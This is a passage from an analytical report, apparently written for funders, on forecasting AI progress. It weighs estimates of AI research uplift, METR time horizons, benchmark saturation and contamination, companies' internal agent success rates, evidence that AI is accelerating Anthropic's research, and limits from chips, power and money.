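| Present uplift of 4 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of target affects the forecast least. The project's full model puts the target at 32 in the median case, and using that figure makes the forecast date only about four months later. The present uplift matters much more, because a small gain must double several times to become a moderate one. A foundation that starts a two-year project in January 2027 would finish eight months too late if the uplift in August 2026 was 2, but four months early if it was 1.2.

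The evidence on present uplift is poor. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks are too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4. Kokotajlo chose a figure between these, partly because Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. By October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered such polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the company faster by the same factor.

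The doubling time also comes partly from staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain over 1, which represents no uplift, grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, implying a doubling time of about two months. But the second survey covered Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was above the company's long-term trend. Eli Lifland and colleagues treated much of that lead as temporary and lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised his to five months because Greenblatt and Lifland, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

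If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still right because the factor cancels out, but the estimate of present uplift is too high. If they exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic about AI, both estimates are wrong.

Controlled experiments could improve these inputs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

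Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the pilot didn't measure total uplift, which is needed to turn the 1.8 into a doubling time. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.5 on this task, Fable 5 gave 2.7, and the gain (uplift minus 1) more than tripled, from 0.5 to 1.7. If Opus 4.6 gave 3, Fable 5 gave 5.4, and the gain slightly more than doubled, from 2 to 4.4. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to measure total uplift, though it might have been hard to recruit.

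### Does agreement between methods make the date more reliable?

The AI Futures Project also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues report that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement surprised them, and they call it a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts are robust.

The forecast based on time horizons had an obvious weakness. The target was unknown, so the result might have depended entirely on the value the project chose. It is somewhat encouraging that two other quantities, with different weaknesses, gave about the same forecast.

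The three methods are not independent forecasts, because each one sets the same input to the AI Futures Model, the effective compute an Automated Coder would require. The rest of the model turns that requirement into a date, using the same assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. If those assumptions are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The same three people also chose the inputs for every method, and they had already published timelines. This could affect the results even if nobody deliberately adjusted anything, because a forecaster who gets an unexpected date naturally checks the inputs again, and may stop checking when the date looks reasonable.

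Suppose all three methods share an error with a standard deviation of 20 months, and each also has a separate error with a standard deviation of six months. Any two forecasts will usually be within about eight months of each other, but the average of all three will still have a standard error of just over 20 months, hardly better than a single method's. The forecasts' agreement shows only that the separate errors are small.

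The project's own forecasts are a better guide to the uncertainty. Each author weighted the three methods and then gave an overall forecast, assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
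| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their medians are more than two years apart, although they use the same model and evidence. They differ even more about how long it could take, with 40 years between Kokotajlo's latest date and Lifland's. These were their views in August. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the project updated its timelines again after METR's report on Anthropic.

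Agreement between organisations can be misleading too. One METR researcher published a model of when AI research will be almost fully automated, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If the two models' dates match, that is mostly evidence that the simplification worked. Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the shift towards earlier dates across expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, because these sources are more varied. But survey respondents and traders can read the published models, so even these sources aren't fully independent.

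Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders test the influential models by challenging their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. A funder could pay a second team to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, before the team sees the project's results. The team would have to build its own model of progress, and could measure uplift in randomised trials that include people working without AI.

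## Do the measurements behind AI trends reflect real work?

METR's time horizons are a reasonable measure of how well AI models do self-contained software tasks that a program can score, but a much weaker guide to ordinary work. METR's older tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models, and the figures in hours depend on how METR fits its curve. Records from inside OpenAI and Google also show that models have had far less success with employees' everyday research work. A constant gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real work would delay the forecast dates by a fixed amount, but a growing gap would mean the trend overstates how fast models are improving at real work.

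### The measuring ceiling

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about ten months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Two forecasters who start from opposite ends of the interval but agree on everything else could therefore give dates about ten months apart.

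As with Opus 4.6, the interval is wide because METR has few tasks that the model might fail. Only 31 tasks in the current set take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. The previous set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

A rough calculation shows that 31 long tasks give only an imprecise estimate of a model's ability. Suppose a model passes about half of them and would get the same result on each if it tried again. The standard error of its success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/31), or about 9 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 18 points either way. If success falls by 15 points with each doubling of task length, that range equals 1.2 doublings either way, or 2.4 in all, close to the 2.7 in METR's interval. To halve the range, METR would need four times as many long tasks. With four human attempts at each of the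 93 extra tasks, 16 hours per attempt and pay of $100 an hour, wages would come to about $600,000.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. METR explains that models' results are correlated, so an unlucky choice of tasks tends to shift all their horizons in the same direction. A funder can be confident that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5 without knowing whether Mythos Preview's horizon is 10 hours or 50. But a 10% difference between two new models is almost no evidence that one is better.

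In November 2026, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its original tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The new tasks extend the range METR can measure, but estimated lengths are less reliable than timed ones. In a March 2026 note on its older tasks, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

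Errors that vary from task to task partly cancel out, but an error shared by the long tasks could make AI progress appear to speed up as models began to complete them. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### How much the curve matters

For the March note, METR fitted about ten other curves to the same results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

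METR's usual curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve flatter, so the predicted success rate drops below 80% at shorter tasks and stays above 50% until longer ones.

METR illustrated the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

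The table shows how other choices affect the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out published tasks and correct for errors in lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

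Correcting for errors in task lengths lowers the horizon because the tasks estimated to be longest are probably shorter than estimated. Some rank among the longest only because the people who tried them were slow or because someone guessed too high. METR is very uncertain about the size of this correction and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

Leaving out published tasks matters mainly because of a few machine-learning problems, which can add almost five hours to a model's horizon. Opus 4.6 passed them in 86% to 100% of its attempts, while Opus 4.5 passed them in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these problems, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at problems of this kind.

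These choices affect the estimated long-run pace of progress much less. Going from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 took 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, there were 6.3 doublings, or one every 5.5 months. A forecaster who uses only the last year's models has fewer doublings, so the same correction would change the estimated pace more.

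The trend is more certain than its interpretation in hours, partly because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's original ones, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on its tasks well even where "15 minutes" poorly describes what a model can do.

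The same caution applies to other sets of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Fitting a differently shaped curve gave closely matching rankings and horizons of roughly the same size. But the horizons depend on the puzzles and on the people whose times the study used, so it treats them as summaries of one benchmark.

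### What the tasks leave out

METR chose tasks that it could run cheaply and score automatically, which excludes much of what people do at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes five differences that METR itself identified:

- A program scores the result, so the task can't depend much on judgement.
- The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Money, computing power and other resources are rarely tight.
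- One mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt.
- Nothing changes while the AI is working unless the AI changes it.

Witkin argues that METR should have used the result for the messier half of its tasks, which are more like real work, as its main result. No model completed more than 30% of those tasks. But the figure comes from METR's original March 2025 study, and models have improved greatly since then. It is still good evidence that messiness makes tasks harder, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

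He also criticises METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. METR recruited engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, ended up with about three successful times per task and paid people by the hour, so slower workers earned more. METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, which weakens the last objection. Small, unrepresentative samples weaken claims that AI can do "a day's work", but they usually matter less for the growth rate.

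METR's own list of limitations, from January 2026, is almost as critical. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. METR's designers usually look for tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which may favour the kinds of work AI is about to get better at. AI companies can also train models on anything a program can score, so a model may get a lot of practice at work resembling METR's tasks and very little at deciding which experiment is worth running. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

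Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler when the longest measured time horizon was about 12 hours. These projects would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the projects had unusually precise specifications, which let the agents keep checking their own progress.

In its November 2026 update, METR tested judgement more directly. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

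Models are therefore improving at this kind of work too, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a problem for the foundation that might fund an evaluation team, because much of that team's job is designing good tests. A model that can write software unaided for two days might still be unable to decide what the team should test.

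### Saturated and leaked tests

Ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU become less informative as scores approach 100%. In the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise from 90% to 95% is as large an improvement in ability as a rise from 50% to 68%. Faulty questions make this worse, because if 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model will score only 98%. A chart of the scores would then flatten while the models' abilities were still growing.

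Contamination has the opposite effect. When test questions or answers get into a model's training data, scores rise because the model remembers answers. Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks in the largest group METR used had public solutions. In its March note, METR counts about 15% of its newer set as public. When METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some up and some down. If memorised answers were producing the trend, removing them should have lowered nearly all the horizons.

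### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own employees give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared these data with benchmark-based estimates in November 2026. He found that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

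Google DeepMind's data, released with its Gemini Argon model, cover only one period, while OpenAI's cover most of a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report with the same main title, estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The table shows rough time horizons calculated from these four percentages by placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and drawing METR's type of curve through the resulting points.

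| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's figure, although he used more data and adjusted for faulty tasks. The agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. Their 50% horizon grew about as fast as METR's, but their 80% horizon hardly grew.

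Naam's choice of the 80% horizon also makes the gap look larger. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the nine-hour estimate, the benchmark-based 50% horizon is about 45 hours. That is 20 times the internal 50% figure, compared with 33 times at 80%.

Even at the same success rate, the comparison is uneven because METR times skilled people who are new to a project. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code could finish the same task much faster, and Naam accepts that the difference may be as much as tenfold. If it is, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, with no change in what the AI can do.

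The benchmark side of the comparison is also partly a projection. METR's longest measured 80% horizon was about three hours, so Naam extrapolated to nine hours by assuming that every five points on Epoch's index still corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. If that rule fails for the newest models, the gap could be smaller or larger.

Some tasks are also impossible to complete as written. METR reviews its tasks, but a busy researcher may give an agent vague instructions or a broken tool. If 15% of internal tasks are impossible for this reason, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With a curve as flat as OpenAI's in October, this makes the 80% horizon about eight times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.7 times shorter. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks and says that other assumptions would not change his overall conclusions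 much. Still, the 80% horizon depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which nobody has measured well.

Failure can also mean different things on a benchmark and at work. An agent that fails one of METR's tasks gets no credit. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's September report found that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs. A researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent may still have saved most of a day. But the correction can take a lot of time if the researcher doesn't notice the mistake at first. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious errors.

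None of these differences shows that benchmarks and real work agree. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Since success rates vary this much within one company, a single time horizon for "AI research" averages very different jobs.

An agent can sometimes finish a three-day task and still be too unreliable to trust with a 30-minute one. OpenAI can therefore report a low success rate and still make a strong claim about what its agents can do. In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

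METR has also tested AI models on a real research problem whose results a program can measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models a version that volunteers had already improved many times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people need roughly 16 hours of work for each 1%, so Opus 4.8's improvement would have taken them about 24 hours.

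That is much closer to the benchmark horizons than to Naam's 16 minutes. The estimate of human effort is very uncertain, and the result comes from a single problem on which an AI can measure its own progress. But it suggests that being real does not by itself make work hard for AI. The difficulty may depend largely on whether the AI can tell when it has done well.

### A constant gap or a widening one?

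A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI reaches each level on real work about 18 months after it does on benchmarks. If horizons double every seven months, the delay is almost three years.

Suppose a funder wants to know when agents will succeed at 80% of 40-hour research tasks. The benchmark trend starts at nine hours in October 2026 and reaches 40 hours about eight months later. The internal horizon starts at 16 minutes and would take 26 months to reach 40 hours at the same growth rate. But if it doubles only every 19 months, as the rough calculation from OpenAI's data implies, it would take more than 11 years, and adjusting the benchmark forecast by a fixed delay would not correct it.

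Naam believes the gap between benchmark performance and real work is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend. Training could cause such a gap if companies focus on tasks that a program can score and the skills models learn only partly carry over to other work.

The evidence for this is thin, however. It covers a few months at one company, and the estimated growth in the 80% horizon is very sensitive to small errors. If the October success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, its doubling time in the table would be seven months instead of 19. The doubling time for the 50% horizon would only fall from 5.0 months to 4.4.

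According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI acknowledges that its employees may also have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If employees delegate harder tasks over time, the overall success rate can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose that in March, 90% of the delegated tasks were easy and 10% were hard, and agents succeeded at 25% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. The overall rate would be 23%. If by October half the tasks were hard, and agents succeeded at 70% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, the overall rate would be 46%. With March's mix of tasks, October's rate would have been 65%.

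METR's comparisons across fields suggest a constant gap. It found that horizons grew exponentially in a similar way across several kinds of work, although their lengths were very different. But METR could include only work it had scores for, so the comparisons provide little evidence about tasks that need judgement.

A company could settle much of the dispute by keeping a sample of real tasks, with the files and instructions its employees had at the time, and giving the same sample to each new model. Experts would have to grade the work without knowing which model had done it. The sample would need to stay out of training data, and the company would have to publish the results even if unflattering. A foundation could pay for the grading, which is probably the most expensive part.

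Until someone does this, a funder should choose the measure that best matches the ability in question. A program can easily check whether an AI has broken into a computer system, so companies can train models to do it. The funder should therefore use the benchmark trend to set deadlines for research on defending against AI hacking. If a plan relies on AI agents to choose research questions or design evaluations, the funder should assume a much longer wait and keep enough money for people to do that work in the meantime.

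## Why might an AI trend speed up, slow down or stop?

A trend in AI capability can speed up when developers find a better way to train models, or when AI starts doing part of the research. It can slow down when chips, electricity, data or money run short. There is fairly good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics has recently accelerated. Researchers disagree about the cause, and nobody can reliably predict how long the acceleration will last.

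Differences in pace add up over several doublings. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks can reliably measure, to 2,000 hours, about a working year, is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. That would take 49 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, but only 25 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. If a foundation starts a three-year project when AI reaches 16 hours, it will finish about a year before AI reaches 2,000 hours at the slower pace, and about a year after at the faster one.

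### Choosing where the trend starts

The seven-month doubling time comes from models released since 2019, while 3.6 months lies between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. If growth sped up partway through, a line fitted to the whole period averages the slower and faster rates. Suppose horizons doubled every eight months for four years and then every four months for two years. That is 12 doublings in 72 months, an average of one every six months. Extending this average for another two years gives a 16-fold rise, while extending the recent pace gives a 64-fold rise.

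The starting date can matter more than the statistical error in either estimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, seven doublings would take 24 to 36 months, at least a year less than the 49 months implied by the other estimate.

Anyone who tries enough starting dates will probably find one after which progress looks faster, partly because companies release models at irregular intervals. A better test of whether progress sped up is whether a curve with a break in it would have predicted later progress more accurately than a straight line.

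Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of eight curves on four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a specific date. Researchers fitted each curve to data from only the early AI models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. A more flexible curve can usually match old data more closely, but in this test it also has to predict new data.

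Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting two separate trend lines, one for older models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. The jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while the faster improvement brings distant milestones forward the most.

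The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on this kind of work. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a break in the trend. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the results support a break but don't settle how fast growth is now.

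The growth rate of a total can rise even if each part grows at a steady rate. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share grew. This effect will fade once Anthropic earns most of the revenue, and the total can then keep accelerating only if the companies' own growth rates rise.

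### Growth faster than exponential

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

Seven doublings take about 23 months instead of 31.5, and 20 doublings take about 40 months. As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite time horizon in under four years.

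The forecasters behind the timeline model published with *AI 2027* gave this curve about 40% of the weight. In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model. Every simulation assumed that each doubling would take exactly 10% less time than the last, although few other inputs affected the result as much. The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and this 10%, not on how capable AI is at the start. When a reader reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

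titotal also pointed out that the model's "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially too, because the forecasters separately assumed that AI would speed up research. Past data could not settle which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements about equally well, and one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters' main argument for shrinking doubling times was that someone who can do one-month tasks needs few new skills to do two-month tasks, whereas going from one-day to two-day tasks is harder. titotal doubted that this was true of AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. This suggests that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length, but it is no reason to expect each doubling to take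 10% less time than the last.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about method but agreed to remove one of the arguments for the curve, conceded that a widely shared chart did not represent the model's results, and allowed for uncertainty about the 10% in a revised version. The AI Futures Project published a successor model in December 2025. It still has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, and one reader who chose the neutral value got a forecast of no Automated Coder until 2042.

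The critique shows that the early dates depended heavily on an assumption the data could not support, but not that the assumption was false. Progress has sped up since, which could be a shift to a faster steady pace or the start of doubling times that keep getting shorter.

The better argument that doubling times will keep getting shorter is that AI helps to build its successors. That will happen only if AI speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of ability makes research 20% faster. If the next doubling takes 10% more work than the last one, it will take 1.1/1.2, or 92%, as long, and progress will keep accelerating. If it takes 30% more work, it will take 108% as long, and progress will slow down even though AI is helping more than before.

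### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

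The data included three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7. thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that the underlying pace did not change.

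If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, as METR estimates, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, says the timing fits because the acceleration began around when Claude models became able to write code unaided for hours. METR thinks other causes were also important in late 2025. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

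METR had not expected a clear acceleration in AI progress. According to its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power, so an acceleration would be surprising. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, but they still disagreed about how to interpret it.

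The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the same scores that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and he allows for the one-off jump in ability that larger runs usually bring. If a trend began with a seven-month doubling time, seven doublings would take 35 months at 1.4 times the pace and 26 months at 1.9 times.

Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable motive, since a faster race would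 make the risks worse, but the secrecy also means that the 80% estimate rests almost entirely on METR's judgement.

METR lists reasons why its estimate of the speed-up could be too high. Infobae mentions two: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is catching up can double its pace while the world's best models improve no faster. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it after testing it against public data.

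Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, put more weight on spending. According to Naam's summary, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they left AI's own contribution open. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They could both be right, because companies also spend money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents as research assistants. The two analyses could also classify an agent's work differently, one as extra spending and the other as help from AI.

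Whether spending or AI caused the speed-up matters most to a forecaster when budgets stop growing so fast. Progress should then slow down again if spending caused most of the speed-up, but the faster pace could last or increase further if AI caused it and research isn't getting harder too quickly.

### Limits on chips, power, data and money

METR found no sign of a shortage that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. The case for a slowdown is stronger for later years.

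Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the recent pace partly to resources that already existed when ChatGPT appeared. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Developers also had a huge stock of digital text to train on. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. A chip maker can convert a production line only once and then has to build new factories. Developers have also used much of the easily available text, though they keep finding ways to generate more training data.

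Electricity supply is hard to expand quickly. Suppose computing capacity keeps growing fivefold a year while chips do 40% more work each year for the same power. Electricity use would still grow about 3.6-fold a year, or more than 160-fold in four years. Power companies could hardly add that much, so either capacity will have to grow more slowly or chip efficiency will have to improve much faster.

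Growth in the computation used to develop AI could slow somewhat and still be very fast. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that the total computation ever used to develop AI would grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, or roughly three- to fourfold a year from March 2025.

A shortage of money could slow AI's growth before a shortage of electricity does. In *¿Podrá el auge de la IA generar suficientes ingresos para ser sostenible?* (2026), carried by Infobae, The Economist calculates that AI needs about $3 trillion in revenue by 2030 for planned data centres to earn a normal return. That is almost a tenth of what all workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now earn in pay and benefits. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia's share price was about 30% below its recent peak. CoreWeave, which runs data centres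 for AI, had lost two thirds of its value since May before rising 25% in a day. Investors were still eager to buy shares in Anthropic, however. Falling share prices are a poor guide to what AI can do, but they matter to forecasters because they make it more expensive to raise money for new data centres.

A slowdown partway through can delay a milestone by years. Suppose AI's horizon must double seven times to grow from 16 hours to a working year, and the first three doublings take seven months each. Growth in training compute then falls from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, and every other source of progress slows in proportion. The remaining four doublings would take about 28 months each, so AI would reach the milestone in about 11 years instead of about four. The delay would be shorter if AI did enough of the research to make up for some of the missing compute.

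### Does every exponential flatten?

Sceptics often object that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Scott Alexander accepts this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). The airspeed record, for example, rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

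Alexander replies that knowing a trend will level off doesn't tell anyone when it will. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar power's growth. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, a business school, predicted that growth in METR's time horizons would slow down, and the next model quickly proved them wrong. Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, and there are also trends that forecasters extended for too long. But his examples show that people often predict a slowdown just because growth has lasted longer than seems natural.

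Past measurements can't reveal a distant ceiling either. METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. A standard S-curve falls below exponential growth by a fraction equal to the current level divided by the ceiling. If time horizons are now 16 hours and will level off at 1,000 hours, they are only 1.6% below the exponential. Nobody could detect that gap, because METR's estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two.

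Alexander recommends *Lindy's law* for someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. This is the assumption that the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. If we count from 2019, AI's rapid progress has lasted seven years, so it has a 7/9 (78%) chance of continuing for at least two more and a 22% chance of changing sooner.

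At a seven-month doubling time, getting from 16 hours to a working year would take another 49 months, and Lindy's law gives the trend a 63% chance of lasting that long. The faster trend would take only 25 months. But if it began in early 2024, it was less than two and a half years old when METR's measurements reached 16 hours, so its chance of lasting that long is about 53%. Either trend could end by speeding up.

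Forecasters know something about data centres, chip supply and finance, so they shouldn't rely on Lindy's law alone. Alexander asks sceptics who think they understand the causes to show their calculations of data centre growth and algorithmic progress, and anyone who extends the trend for another decade should do the same.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Even if a trend continues, it covers only the abilities someone is measuring. Erdil argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but much worse for tasks it can't do at all. If every model so far has scored zero on a test, extending the scores in a straight line leads to the forecast that AI will never pass.

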